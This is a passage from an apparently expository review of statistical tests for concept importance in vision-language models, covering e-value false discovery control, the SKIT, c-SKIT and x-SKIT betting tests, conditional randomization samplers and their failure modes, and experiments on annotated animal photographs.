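The justification is a property called self-consistency. If a procedure calls R of m concepts important, each of those R must have an e-value of at least m/(αR). *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (2022) gives a short proof that this property is enough to limit the expected share of wrong findings. Each wrong finding adds 1/R to that share, and by self-consistency, 1/R is at most α/m times the concept's e-value. An unimportant concept's expected e-value is at most 1, so with m₀ unimportant concepts, the expected share of wrong findings is at most αm₀/m. With α = 0.05 and 12 unimportant concepts out of 20, that is 3%. The proof allows any dependence among the e-values, which matters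 because scores for "stripes" and "striped pattern" come from the same embeddings.

The greedy procedure is stricter than it needs to be. The e-BH procedure, developed by Ruodu Wang and Aaditya Ramdas, finds the largest number k such that k concepts have e-values of at least m/(αk), and selects those concepts as important. If two concepts finish with a wealth of 250 and the other 18 with almost nothing, e-BH selects both, since the threshold for two is 200. The greedy procedure selects neither, because no concept reached 400. If all 20 concepts finished at 21, e-BH would select all of them and the greedy procedure would still select none.

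### Stopping when the results look good

The proof above assumes that each concept contributes a valid e-value. Whether a wealth process provides one depends on when the analyst records the wealth, and two papers from 2025 describe ways this can fail.

Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure*, consider an analyst who watches all the tests together and stops them at the same moment. In their counterexample, a bettor starts with a wealth of 1, which grows by half when a fair coin lands heads and halves when it lands tails. A second test reveals the first coin's next toss. The analyst always plays one round, and plays a second only if she knows it will be heads. The four equally likely outcomes are 2.25, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.5. They average 1.25, so the stopped wealth is not an e-value, whose expected value can be at most 1 under the null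 hypothesis. In the worst case, this kind of shared information could multiply the FDR bound by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of concepts tested. For 20 concepts that is 3.6, which would turn 5% into 18%.

Wang and colleagues also show that the problem disappears if every new observation is independent of everything the analyst has already seen across all the tests. A concept audit meets this condition if all 20 tests go through the same images in the same random order, one image per round. It may not if each test shuffles the images separately, because the stripes test could then use an image in round 1 that the grass test won't reach until round 150.

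The other difficulty arises when an analyst applies e-BH to the highest wealth each test has ever reached, a case that Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide (2025) study in *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes*. Using the highest wealth is safe for a single test, because Ville's inequality limits the probability that the maximum crosses a given threshold. But the maximum is not an e-value, since nobody can know at the time that the wealth has peaked. They construct two dependent tests, both with true null hypotheses, for which the FDR is about 1.08α.

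Teneggi and Sulam's greedy procedure uses past wealth in this way. Suppose the wealth for "grass" peaks at 210 in round 10 and has fallen to 5 by round 33, when the wealth for "stripes" reaches 400. It becomes clear only in round 33 that 200 is enough for a second concept, but the procedure still counts grass as important because of its earlier peak. The procedure's self-consistency proof does not cover this use of past wealth.

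The example from Tavyrikov and colleagues does not break the greedy procedure, because all null hypotheses in it are true. In that situation, the procedure makes an error only if some wealth reaches m/α, which has a probability of at most α/m for each concept and so at most α in total. The proof has a gap when some concepts are truly important and lower the threshold for the rest. The practical risk looks small even for e-BH, since using the maxima kept the FDR below α in Tavyrikov and colleagues' simulation with 200 correlated hypotheses.

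An analyst can easily get the full guarantee by freezing each concept's wealth when it reaches 400, letting the other tests run until the images are used up, and applying e-BH to the 20 resulting numbers. Each of these is an e-value because the decision to freeze uses only what she knew at the time. Tavyrikov and colleagues also describe a correction that allows looking back, which replaces the maximum M with √M − 1. To reach 400 after this correction, M has to exceed 160,000, which takes 66 rounds at a steady 20% gain, twice as many as without it.

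### Does faster rejection mean greater importance?

Teneggi and Sulam rank concepts by rejection time. If the test for "stripes" rejects sooner than the test for "grass", they take stripes to be more important. They argue that p-values cannot be used to rank concepts this way because these do not measure effect size.

Theory gives this some support. Shekhar and Ramdas (2021), in *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting*, built the kernel test that SKIT is based on and showed that it needs fewer observations when the two distributions are easier to tell apart. *Universal Log-Optimality for General Classes of e-processes and Sequential Hypothesis Tests* (2025) explains that bounds on the expected rejection time usually have the form log(1/α) divided by a measure of how easy the problem is. Rejection times also fell in Teneggi and Sulam's simulations as they made the dependence stronger.

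The strength of a dependence only partly determines how easy it is to detect. When payoffs are small, the best growth rate of log wealth is roughly the squared mean payoff divided by twice the mean squared payoff. *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models* (Reyero-Lobo, Meziu and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula of the same form, with both signal and noise terms, for a related test. The payoffs depend on the kernel, its bandwidth and the function that maps D into the allowed range.

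These choices affect how many rounds the bettor needs, even when the dependence between zebra and stripes stays the same. Suppose half the images have a high zebra score, and stripes are high in 60% of those images and in 40% of the others. Suppose also that the bettor already knows the right ρ and the best stake. With the all-or-nothing similarity used above, D is 0.2 when the two images follow the pattern (18% of rounds), −0.2 when they go against it (8%), and zero otherwise. Her wealth reaches 20 after about 200 rounds. If a wider bandwidth makes high and low values half similar, D shrinks to ±0.05 and she needs about 640 rounds. If she instead replaces tanh with the sign of D, which is equally valid, she needs about 150.

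Podkopaev and colleagues deal with the scale problem by dividing D by the typical spread of its past values before applying tanh. Teneggi and Sulam's formula omits this scaling. They set the bandwidth to the median distance between scores in their synthetic experiments and to the 90th percentile for a dataset of animal photographs. *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026) adjusts both the stake and part of the kernel to maximise the wealth the bettor would have earned on past data.

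Using the same settings for every concept makes the times more comparable, but doesn't remove the problem. For example, a concept might appear in only 2% of images, all of which have a high zebra score. Under the first set-up above, its test takes about 3,800 rounds, compared with about 200 for stripes. With the sign function in place of tanh, the tests take about 220 and 150 rounds. The rejection time therefore depends on both how strongly a concept is related to the prediction and how often it appears, and the payoff function determines how much each matters.

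Chance also affects the ranking. In the version that takes 150 rounds on average, the standard deviation of the rejection time is about 120 rounds, so two equally important concepts could easily have very different rejection times in a single run. Teneggi and Sulam average over 100 runs on independently drawn samples, which makes the ranking much steadier but gives up some of the savings from stopping early.

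The greedy procedure can distort the ranking of concepts because it times them against different thresholds. Suppose the wealth for stripes grows by 20% per round and the wealth for grass by 19%. Stripes reaches 400 first, in round 33, and is selected first. The threshold for grass then drops to 200, which grass had already reached in round 31. Teneggi and Sulam sort concepts by these adjusted times, which would put grass ahead of stripes. Timing every concept against the same threshold avoids this.

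Teneggi and Sulam say that guarantees on the rejection times of their tests are still an open question. The growth theorem from Podkopaev and colleagues covers only payoffs without tanh. For the tanh version, they prove only that false positives stay below α. Even a similar theorem for tanh might not be enough to justify a ranking. To show that the test for stripes will reject before the test for grass, we need an upper limit on the time for stripes that is below a lower limit on the time for grass. For noisy payoffs, the growth rate guaranteed by the existing theorem is less than a fifth of the upper bound for an ideal bettor, so we still couldn't order concepts of fairly different importance.

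A ranking that didn't depend on the kernel would need a different target. Ramdas shows that, for telling two distributions apart, the best possible growth rate is twice their Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much they differ. Ramdas also constructs tests that approach this rate as data accumulate. Until concept tests have something similar, it seems best to treat large differences in average rejection time as a rough guide to which dependence is easier to detect, and to ignore small ones.

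## How is one concept tested while the others are held fixed?

SKIT, the betting test for global marginal importance, swaps concept scores between two images. This doesn't work for conditional importance. Swapping the grass scores of a zebra photograph and a kitchen photograph breaks the link between grass and the prediction, but also the link between grass and stripes, so a difference after the swap could come from either. A conditional test needs replacement scores for grass that keep their usual relationship with the other concepts.

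### The conditional randomization test

Candès and colleagues introduced a test of this kind, the conditional randomization test (CRT). To find out whether the zebra score depends on grass given the other concepts, an analyst takes these steps:

1. Compute a statistic that measures how strongly the predictions and the grass scores are related, such as their correlation.
2. Replace every image's grass score with a random draw from the distribution of grass scores among images with the same other scores. Leave the predictions and the other scores as they are.
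3. Recompute the statistic, and repeat the replacement many times.
4. Count how often the replaced data give a statistic at least as extreme as the real one, and turn the count into a p-value as in the shuffling test.

The draws don't use the prediction. If grass adds no information about the prediction once we know the other scores, the real grass scores are just one more set of draws, and the real statistic should not stand out from the statistics computed with the draws.

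The earlier example with normal scores shows how the CRT differs from a shuffling test. The prediction was the stripes score itself, and grass had a correlation of 0.6 with stripes. Grass therefore has a correlation of 0.6 with the prediction, while shuffled grass scores have a correlation of about 0, so a shuffling test rejects. For the CRT, we draw each grass score from a normal distribution with mean 0.6 times the image's stripes score and standard deviation 0.8. The drawn scores also have a correlation of about 0.6 with the prediction, so the CRT does not reject. This is correct because grass gives no information about the prediction beyond what stripes already gives.

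For the other head from that example, ŷ = h₁ − 0.6h₂, the prediction has a correlation of 0 with the real grass scores but 0.48 with the drawn ones. A two-sided CRT detects that grass matters because the real correlation is unusually low.

The CRT is valid for any statistic and makes no assumption about how the prediction depends on the concepts, but the analyst must know how each concept score is distributed given the others. Candès and colleagues say that they "merely shift the burden of knowledge" from the outcome to the variables that might explain it. They consider this reasonable when researchers control those variables or have many measurements of them without outcomes. Concept audits resemble the second case, because anyone can compute concept scores by running unlabelled photographs through the encoder.

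### From input features to concepts

Researchers first used this idea to explain networks through their input features. Teneggi and Sulam credit this use to Collin Burns, Jesse Thomason and Wesley Tansey (2020) and to their own explanation randomization test (XRT), developed with Beepul Bharti and Yaniv Romano in 2023. Both methods test features of a single input. For example, to test the patch of a photograph that shows a bird's wing, an analyst would keep the rest of the picture, fill the patch with other content that plausibly fits its surroundings, and compare the network's outputs. The null hypothesis is that the observed content of the patch does not affect the distribution of the output.

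Filling in patches with plausible content requires a generative model of images, such as a diffusion model. For 20 concept scores, an analyst can instead look up stored images with similar scores. This works much less well for pixels. *Empirically Calibrated Conditional Independence Tests* (Pan, de Mathelin and Tansey, 2026) points out that methods based on similarity tend to lose power when there are many variables, because all samples are then far apart. Looking up stored images also makes it easy to change the list of concepts. The analyst only has to take the dot products of the stored embeddings with the new directions, whereas a generative model of the scores would need retraining for every new list.

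### c-SKIT: conditional importance over a population

Teneggi and Sulam combine the CRT with betting. Their test for global conditional importance, c-SKIT, uses one new image per round. The analyst records its prediction ŷ, its score zⱼ for the tested concept and its other scores z₋ⱼ, then draws a replacement score z̃ⱼ given z₋ⱼ. The payoff is

κ = tanh(ρ(ŷ, zⱼ, z₋ⱼ) − ρ(ŷ, z̃ⱼ, z₋ⱼ))

where ρ comes from earlier rounds. It measures how much more often similar combinations occurred with real scores than with drawn ones. If the null hypothesis is true, the real and drawn combinations have the same distribution and are interchangeable, so the bet is fair.

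Suppose 20 earlier images all had high stripes scores. Eight of the ten with a high zebra score contained grass, as did two of the ten with a low zebra score. Half the images contained grass, so the sampler (the procedure that draws replacement scores) drew "grass" for five images in each group. With the all-or-nothing similarity used earlier, ρ is 8/20 − 5/20 = 0.15 for a high zebra score with grass, and 2/20 − 5/20 = −0.15 for a high zebra score without it. If the next image has a high zebra score and contains grass, but the sampler draws "no grass", the payoff is tanh(0.15 − (−0.15)) = tanh(0.3) ≈ 0.29. A stake of 0.2 then raises the bettor's wealth by about 6%. If the sampler also draws "grass", the payoff is zero.

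The original CRT replaces the scores of the whole dataset, typically about a hundred times. c-SKIT needs only one draw per round and can stop early, but it still takes more computation than SKIT. Teneggi and Sulam give its running time as proportional to T × m × τ², where T is the sampler's running time, m the number of concepts and τ the number of rounds. The sampler they use is slow because every new image has different scores for the other concepts, so it needs its own conditional distribution.

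### x-SKIT: conditional importance for one input

For local conditional importance, Teneggi and Sulam use a test called x-SKIT. Take the photograph of a springer spaniel in water from earlier, with "water" as the only concept in the set S and "fishing" as the tested concept. In each round, the analyst draws one embedding that matches the photograph's water score and another that matches both its water and its fishing scores. Both go through the classifier head, which gives two predictions, and the payoff is

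κ = tanh(ρ(prediction with fishing matched) − ρ(prediction without))

Here ρ compares a prediction with those from earlier rounds. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the springer score was above 0.5 for 50% of the embeddings with fishing matched and for 30% of the rest. With all-or-nothing similarity, ρ is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 for a high prediction and 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2 for a low one. If matching fishing gives a high prediction and the other draw gives a low one, the payoff is tanh(0.4) ≈ 0.38. This happens in 35% of rounds. The opposite happens in 15%, with a payoff of −0.38, so the bettor gains on average.

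x-SKIT differs from the XRT in what it holds fixed, which is a set of concept scores rather than parts of the picture. It also doesn't need to generate pictures, because the head acts on embeddings. The photograph stays the same from round to round, so the sampler can reuse its calculations, which makes x-SKIT cheaper than c-SKIT.

Teneggi and Sulam run 100 tests per concept to average over random sets S, each containing one, two or four other concepts. With 14 concepts, there are 13 possible sets of size one for each concept tested, so 100 tests probably cover nearly all of them. There are 715 sets of size four, so 100 tests cover at most a seventh of them.

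The resulting average is harder to interpret than a single test. If half the runs reject, the concept may matter strongly given some sets and not at all given others. In their experiments with bird photographs, Teneggi and Sulam call a concept important if its share of rejections exceeds α (5%). This rule is lenient, because if the runs were independent and each had a false positive rate of exactly 5%, an unimportant concept would still exceed 5 rejections in 100 runs about 38% of the time. The real figure is probably smaller, since betting tests that stop after a few hundred rounds usually have a false positive rate below α, but a higher cut-off would be safer.

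### How the samplers work

Both tests need draws from conditional distributions that nobody knows exactly. Teneggi and Sulam estimate them from a stored collection of embeddings with a method called weighted kernel density estimation. To draw a new grass score for an image in c-SKIT, the sampler

1. compares the image's 19 other scores with those of every stored image, and gives each stored image a weight that falls with distance according to a bell curve of width ν,
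2. picks one stored image at random, with probability proportional to its weight,
3. takes that image's grass score and adds a little normally distributed noise.

The width ν determines how similar a stored image must be to count. Teneggi and Sulam set it through the effective sample size,

n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Ten images with equal weights have an effective sample size (n_eff) of 10. If one image has a weight of 1 and the other nine have 0.01 each, n_eff is about 1.2. Teneggi and Sulam adjust ν so that n_eff is 2,000 for every concept.

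x-SKIT needs whole embeddings with several hundred entries, which are much harder to draw than single scores. The sampler keeps the fixed scores as they are and draws the remaining concept scores by the same weighting method. It then retrieves the stored embedding whose concept scores are closest to this combination. The head therefore only ever receives embeddings of real images, so it can't give strange predictions for artificial inputs. The disadvantage is that the retrieved embedding matches the fixed scores only approximately.

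For the bird photographs, human annotators had marked each concept as present or absent, so Teneggi and Sulam could pick at random among images that matched exactly.

### What happens when the sampler is wrong

The guarantee on false positives assumes that the draws come from the true conditional distribution. Teneggi and Sulam confirmed the false positive rate in simulations where they could draw from that distribution exactly. Those simulations don't show how the tests behave on real photographs, where the draws come from estimated samplers.

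The effective sample size of 2,000 is a concern because it may be too large for close matching on 19 scores at once. Imagenette, one of the datasets used, has 9,469 training images, so each draw comes from a neighbourhood that in effect includes about a fifth of them. If the 19 other scores are independent and normally distributed, the bell curve has to be about 1.7 standard deviations wide to reach an effective sample size of 2,000. For a typical image, the centre of the neighbourhood then lies only a quarter of the way from the average image to the image itself. If the image has a stripes score of 2, for example, the sampler draws from images whose average stripes score is about 0.5.

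This can produce false positives. Suppose again that the prediction equals the stripes score, so grass has no conditional importance, and that grass and stripes have a correlation of 0.6. Grass scores drawn with this sampler would correlate with the prediction at only about 0.15, while the real scores correlate with it at 0.6. With enough rounds, c-SKIT would therefore report grass as important.

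Real concept scores are correlated, so 19 of them behave like a smaller number of independent ones. With five independent scores, the neighbourhood's centre would be about halfway to the image, and with one it would be 94% of the way. The error may therefore be smaller on real data than in the example, but it doesn't disappear.

Teneggi and Sulam acknowledge that a larger n_eff weakens the conditioning. In the limit, all stored images have equal weight and the sampler draws from the concept's marginal distribution, ignoring the other concepts. The test then moves closer to a marginal test, but it isn't equivalent to SKIT because the payoff of c-SKIT also compares the concept's score with the other concepts' scores. The bettor can therefore profit whenever the sampler gets that relationship wrong, regardless of the predictions. For example, a head that gives every image the same zebra score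 would eventually appear to depend on grass.

An analyst can check the sampler by running c-SKIT with random numbers in place of the predictions, which makes every null hypothesis true. If clearly more than 5% of the tests reject at α = 0.05, the sampler isn't good enough.

x-SKIT has a related problem, because the effective sample size stays at 2,000 however many scores the sampler has to match. Suppose "water" is the only concept in S, and we add a concept that has nothing to do with anything else. With independent normal scores, the neighbourhood's centre goes from 94% to 77% of the way to the photograph's water score. The draws for the remaining concepts are then less closely tied to water, which could change the predictions and make the added concept look important. The rounds of x-SKIT are also simulated, so the analyst can run as many as she likes. Any small difference between the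 two samplers will eventually lead to a rejection, even if the null hypothesis is true. Teneggi and Sulam stop at 200 rounds on real photographs, which limits the damage but doesn't restore the guarantee.

A wrong sampler can raise the CRT's false positive rate by at most the total variation distance between the estimated and the true conditional distribution. Berrett and colleagues derived this bound, and Reyero-Lobo and colleagues describe it in their paper on sequential tests. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. The bound holds for every statistic but is often too pessimistic to be useful. For example, if the sampler's mean is off by a tenth of a standard deviation for each of 400 images, the distance over all 400 is 0.68, so the bound guarantees only that a test at the 5% level has a false positive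 rate of at most about 73%.

### Why no test works for every distribution

A better sampler would help, but no method can remove the problem entirely. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that a conditional independence test can't be both valid for all continuous distributions and powerful. For a prediction Ŷ, a concept score Zⱼ and the other scores Z₋ⱼ, their theorem can be put as follows:

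Suppose a test rejects with probability at most α for every continuous joint distribution in which Ŷ ⫫ Zⱼ | Z₋ⱼ. Then it also rejects with probability at most α for every continuous joint distribution in which Ŷ and Zⱼ are dependent given Z₋ⱼ.

Such a test is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random with probability α. The theorem holds for any sample size, even when all the variables are bounded.

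No two images have exactly the same continuous scores, so an analyst can never compare images that agree on all other concepts. Suppose the grass score and the prediction are strongly related among images with similar stripes scores. The stripes score could still encode the grass score in its tenth decimal place and beyond. Anyone who knew the stripes score exactly would then also know the grass score, so the grass score would add no information about the prediction. No finite sample can rule out every code of this kind, however absurd it seems for a real network. A test that is valid for all distributions has to allow for such codes, so it can never confidently reject the hypothesis that grass adds nothing.

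Marginal tests don't have this difficulty, because shuffling gives a valid test whatever the distribution. The difficulty also goes away if the other concepts take only a few values. If the only other concept were whether an image has stripes, we could test marginal independence separately among images with and without stripes, then combine the results. But 19 yes-or-no concepts would give more than 500,000 groups, most of which would contain no images.

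A conditional test therefore needs some assumption about the distribution. Shah and Peters note that the problem becomes testable if the analyst knows how the concept score is distributed given the other scores, and the CRT and c-SKIT assume she does. If she has to estimate that distribution, she must assume it is simple enough to estimate well, which the data alone can't confirm.

### Tests with other assumptions

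Shah and Peters propose a test that needs only two averages instead of a full conditional distribution. Their generalised covariance measure (GCM) works like this:

1. Predict the concept score from the other concept scores with any regression method, and subtract the prediction from the real score to get a residual.
2. Do the same for the network's output.
3. Multiply the two residuals for each image.
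4. Divide the mean of these products by their standard deviation, and multiply by the square root of the number of images.

If the null hypothesis is true and the regressions are good enough, the result approximately follows a standard normal distribution. With 400 images, a mean product of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the result is √400 × 0.05 / 0.5 = 2, which gives a p-value of about 0.046.

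"Good enough" means the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the number of images. With 10,000 images, for example, both errors could be somewhat below 0.01, or one could be larger if the other is smaller. Shah and Peters consider this requirement mild.

The GCM detects a dependence only if the residuals are correlated on average. It would miss the dependence in the earlier example of two coins, because the first coin's effect on the outcome changes sign with the second coin and averages to zero. Shah and Peters show that testing for any dependence between the residuals, rather than only for correlation, can give false positives. If the spread of both residuals grows with a third variable, large residuals tend to occur together even when the null hypothesis is true.

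The GCM seems well suited to concept audits. The images used in an audit need no labels, so an analyst can often fit the regressions on thousands of them. The GCM also needs no sampler. In the grass example, a linear regression on 9,469 images would estimate the slope of 0.6 with a standard error of about 0.01, whereas the neighbourhood sampler behaved as if the slope were 0.15. A linear regression works this well only if the relationship is close to linear.

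*Semi-knockoffs* (Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial, 2026) also replaces the conditional distribution with regressions. It tests which features matter for an outcome, using any trained predictive model. The method creates two artificial versions of the tested feature, one from a regression on the other features and one from a regression on the other features and the outcome. It then adds a residual from a random observation to each version. If the feature is unimportant, the outcome doesn't help to predict it, so the two versions have the same distribution and the model's errors should be similar for both. If the feature is important, the version that used the outcome tends to give smaller errors.

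Unlike many tests of this kind, this one doesn't require data that the model wasn't trained on, which gives it more power in small samples. The false positive guarantee holds exactly if the two regression functions are known. For estimated regressions, the paper proves that the distributions of the two sets of errors converge under certain conditions, and conjectures that this is enough to control false positives. The experiments support the conjecture. In simulations with 300 observations and 50 features, including one strongly correlated with an unimportant feature, a version that averages over five sets of random residuals had the highest power of the methods compared.

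In a February 2026 paper, Pan and colleagues instead accept that an existing test may be inaccurate and measure how inaccurate it can get. They keep the real features but invent outcomes for them, so they know which features matter. They search for the invented outcomes that make the test produce the most false findings, then tighten the test's threshold to compensate. Suppose the worst outcomes lead to a false discovery rate of 20% when the test is set to 8%. An analyst who wants a rate of 20% would then set the test to 8%.

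The method works if the true relationship between features and outcome is in the class searched. If the class is too narrow, the correction may be too small, and if it is too broad, the test loses power. Pan and colleagues tested the method on real gene expression data with invented outcomes, using 200 cell lines and 25 genes at a time. The method brought the false discovery rate of the GCM and of a variant of the CRT back to the target, and both found more of the true genes than an earlier correction method whenever the target had to be met. An analyst could apply the same idea to a concept audit by keeping the real concept scores and inventing predictions. The random-number check described above is the simplest version of this.

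The October 2026 paper by Reyero-Lobo and colleagues is the closest of these to c-SKIT because it also uses betting and a sampler, but its payoff is different. They train a model to predict the outcome from all the features. In each round, they compare the model's error on the real data with its error after replacing one feature with a draw from the sampler. The bettor gains if the replacement increases the error.

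This makes the test less sensitive to a poor sampler. If a feature is unimportant, a well-trained model hardly uses it, so even a badly drawn replacement has little effect on the error. Reyero-Lobo and colleagues prove that with a fixed stake λ, the false positive rate is at most about

α × exp(λ × sum of aₜbₜ over all rounds)

where aₜ is the error of the sampler in round t and bₜ measures how much the model still depends on the unimportant feature. With α = 0.05, a stake of 0.2 and 400 rounds, the bound is 5.4% if each product aₜbₜ is 0.001, and 11% if each is 0.01. The full bound also includes a small term for the chance that the estimates are worse than assumed.

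The result doesn't apply to c-SKIT, whose payoff compares concept scores directly, without a trained model. If every image had the same zebra score, a model trained to predict that score would ignore grass, and the payoff would be zero however bad the sampler was. To use this test in a concept audit, an analyst would train a small model to predict the network's output from the concept scores. An inaccurate model would reduce the test's power but wouldn't make the test invalid.

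Reyero-Lobo and colleagues tried their tests on data about HIV mutations and drug resistance. None of the tests rejected the null hypothesis for a mutation believed to be unimportant, and all of them rejected it for a mutation with a large effect. Testing one unimportant mutation gives little evidence about the false positive rate, so the theorem is the stronger argument.

Of these four methods, the GCM has come closest to being used on concepts. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* applies it to units and groups of units inside a network trained on DNA, in a procedure called CUTTIE. Those units are not named concept directions, and the outcome is the measured activity of the DNA instead of the network's prediction. Experiments with the other three methods use input features such as genes and mutations. c-SKIT and x-SKIT remain the tests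 with published results for named concepts and a network's own predictions, and their samplers are the part that most needs replacing.

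## Do the tests find the right concepts in experiments?

Teneggi and Sulam tried their tests on two artificial problems and three collections of photographs. In the artificial problems, the right answers follow from the rules that generated the data. For the photographs, nobody knows which concepts influence the models, so the results can only be compared with human descriptions of the pictures or with another model's results.

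### A simulation with three variables

The first problem involves no images and no network. Three normally distributed variables stand in for concept scores. Z₁ has mean 1, Z₂ has mean −1, and Z₃ equals Z₁ plus random noise. The outcome is

Y = S(β₁Z₁ + β₂Z₂Z₃ + β₃Z₃) + a little noise

where S is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each test has a setting in which its null hypothesis is true:

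- If β₂ = 0, the outcome is independent of Z₂, so SKIT should not reject.
- If β₁ = 0, the outcome is independent of Z₁ given Z₂ and Z₃, so c-SKIT should not reject.
- If an observation has Z₃ = 0, the term Z₂Z₃ vanishes. Fixing Z₂ in addition to Z₃ then changes nothing, so x-SKIT should not reject.

Teneggi and Sulam ran each test 100 times on up to 1,000 samples at α = 0.05, and the false positive rate did not exceed α in any of the three settings. A hundred runs can rule out a large excess of false positives but not a small one. If the real rate were 10%, there would still be about a 6% chance of five or fewer rejections.

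c-SKIT detected the dependence on Z₁ with an RBF kernel but never rejected with a linear kernel, however large β₁ was. Teneggi and Sulam attribute this to the linear kernel not being characteristic. With linear kernels, the bettor in c-SKIT can profit only if the average of prediction × tested score × another score differs between real and drawn data. In the earlier example with the head ŷ = h₁ − 0.6h₂ and normal scores centred on zero, all such averages are zero, so a linear c-SKIT could never find that grass matters. The linear kernel did almost as well as the RBF kernel in SKIT, and it also worked in x-SKIT. An analyst who chose a kernel by trying it on marginal tests could therefore end up with a conditional test that finds nothing.

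### Counting coloured digits

The second problem has a trained network. Teneggi and Sulam placed coloured handwritten digits in a 4 by 4 grid and trained a ResNet18, a common image network with 18 layers, to count each kind of digit. After training on 50,000 pictures, its rounded counts were right more than 99% of the time on 10,000 new ones. The pictures followed these rules:

- There are up to two blue zeros and up to two orange threes, chosen independently.
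- There are one to three green fives. In three pictures out of four, their number is one more than the number of blue zeros.
- The number of red threes takes one of two values. If the number of orange threes times the number of green fives is at least 3, the higher value has a probability of 90%, and otherwise 10%.
- Blue twos and purple sevens have nothing to do with red threes.

The tests examined how the predicted number of red threes depends on the predicted numbers of the other digits. SKIT kept the false positive rate at or below α for blue twos and purple sevens, and ranked these two digits last at every sample size from 100 to 1,600. c-SKIT with an RBF kernel also kept the rate at or below α for blue zeros, which affect red threes only through green fives. But with 100 samples, it wrongly ranked blue twos above green fives. Tests with the linear kernel again almost never rejected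 the null hypothesis.

Teneggi and Sulam used x-SKIT to test the importance of green fives in single pictures with zero, one or two orange threes, holding the orange threes fixed. When a picture had at least one orange three, x-SKIT identified the green fives as important in nearly all of 100 runs. When it had none, the product in the third rule was always zero, so the green fives made no difference, and the rejection rate stayed within α. Grad-CAM heatmaps for the same predictions highlighted only the red threes. Teneggi and Sulam conclude that pixel maps can mislead users because they don't show when a prediction depends on green fives.

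This comparison does not show that Grad-CAM missed something the network uses. x-SKIT would also call green fives important for a program that counts red threes perfectly and never looks at green fives. For a picture with two orange threes and three green fives, x-SKIT compares the program's counts on two groups of new pictures. Among pictures with the same numbers of orange threes and green fives, 90% have the higher number of red threes. Among pictures matched only on orange threes, 63% do. The program's counts therefore differ between the groups, and x-SKIT takes that difference to mean that green fives are important.

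The network is probably close to that program. Guessing the number of red threes from the other digits would be right only 90% of the time, so a network with an accuracy above 99% must use the red threes themselves. Grad-CAM was then correct about which parts of the image the network uses, and x-SKIT was correct that the network's output varies with green fives.

Teneggi and Sulam also note that a heatmap on a face does not show whether a model used skin colour, sex or gender. x-SKIT would not show this either, but it would show whether the output varies with those attributes, which may be enough for an auditor who wants to know how a system's decisions differ between groups.

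The digit task also leaves out concept directions and an estimated sampler, the parts of a concept audit that are hardest to get right. Its concept scores were the network's own counts, and its new pictures came from the exact rules behind the original pictures. Teneggi and Sulam rounded the predictions to whole numbers and added uniform noise before testing. If an extra green five had raised the network's raw output from 2.0 to 2.1, rounding would have hidden the change. In effect, the tests recovered those rules from nearly perfect counts.

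### Animals with annotated attributes

The photograph experiments use eight vision-language models: three versions of CLIP, two of OpenCLIP (an open reimplementation), FLAVA, ALIGN and BLIP. Each model's image encoder produces the image embedding. The head for a class is the text embedding of "A photo of a" followed by the class name, and the prediction is the dot product of the two embeddings. All of these heads are linear, so these experiments do not test one advantage Teneggi and Sulam claim for their method, that it can explain nonlinear classifiers.

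The first dataset, Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), has 37,322 photographs of 50 species, and annotators described each species with 85 attributes. Teneggi and Sulam took the ten species that the models classified best. For each, they tested the ten most frequent attributes and ten randomly chosen attributes that the species lacks. For zebras, the present attributes include "stripes", "hooves" and "grazer", and the absent ones include "spots", "tusks" and "blue".

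They ranked the 20 concepts for each species with SKIT, c-SKIT and a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, a competing method that fits a new linear classifier to the concept scores. For the bottleneck model, they trained 100 linear classifiers per species and ranked concepts by average absolute weight. They then compared each method's top ten concepts with the annotations.

The f1 score combines precision (the share of named concepts that are present) with recall (the share of present concepts that the method names). Since each method names ten concepts and ten are present, precision, recall and f1 all equal the number of correct concepts divided by ten. Rank agreement compares two models' concept rankings using a weighted version of Kendall's tau, which gives more weight to the top of the list. It runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. In the unweighted version, a value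 of 0.50 means the two rankings put 75% of concept pairs in the same order.

| | SKIT | c-SKIT | Bottleneck model | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AwA2: f1 score | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| AwA2: rank agreement | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0 |
| AwA2: classification accuracy | 99.50% | 99.50% | 95.11% | – |
| Imagenette: rank agreement | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Imagenette: classification accuracy | 98.99% | 98.99% | 95.85% | – |

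The accuracies of SKIT and c-SKIT are those of the original models, which the tests don't change. They are a good reason not to replace a model with a less accurate bottleneck version, but they don't show whether the explanations are right.

The f1 scores are low. SKIT's 0.65 means that six or seven of its top ten concepts were present, where guessing would give five. Guessing separately for each of ten species would usually give an average f1 score between 0.43 and 0.57. The bottleneck model's score is inside that range, c-SKIT's is at its edge, and SKIT's is clearly above it. c-SKIT scored above 0.5 for all eight models, but these results are weak as separate confirmations because every model was tested on the same species and concept lists.

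The scores behind these averages also vary widely between models. SKIT scored 0.75 for two versions of CLIP, but only 0.55 and 0.57 for the two versions of OpenCLIP. The larger OpenCLIP model classified every test photograph of the ten species correctly, so poor recognition of the animals doesn't explain its low score. For the bottleneck model, the scores listed by model average 0.49, which doesn't match the 0.53 in the main results. The table also lists the same attributes for dalmatians as for elephants, including "tusks" and "tough skin". This may be only a copying error, but if the experiment used that list, the results for dalmatians were scored against the wrong attributes.

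Counting the top ten concepts as findings also bypasses the error control the tests are meant to provide. Teneggi and Sulam explain in *Testing Semantic Importance via Betting*, the NeurIPS version of their paper, that they chose this rule because most concepts had rejection rates above α. If they had counted every concept the tests found important, nearly all 20 would have qualified. Calling all 20 important gives a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, and so an f1 score of 0.67, slightly higher than any of the three methods achieved.

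### Why annotations are a poor answer key

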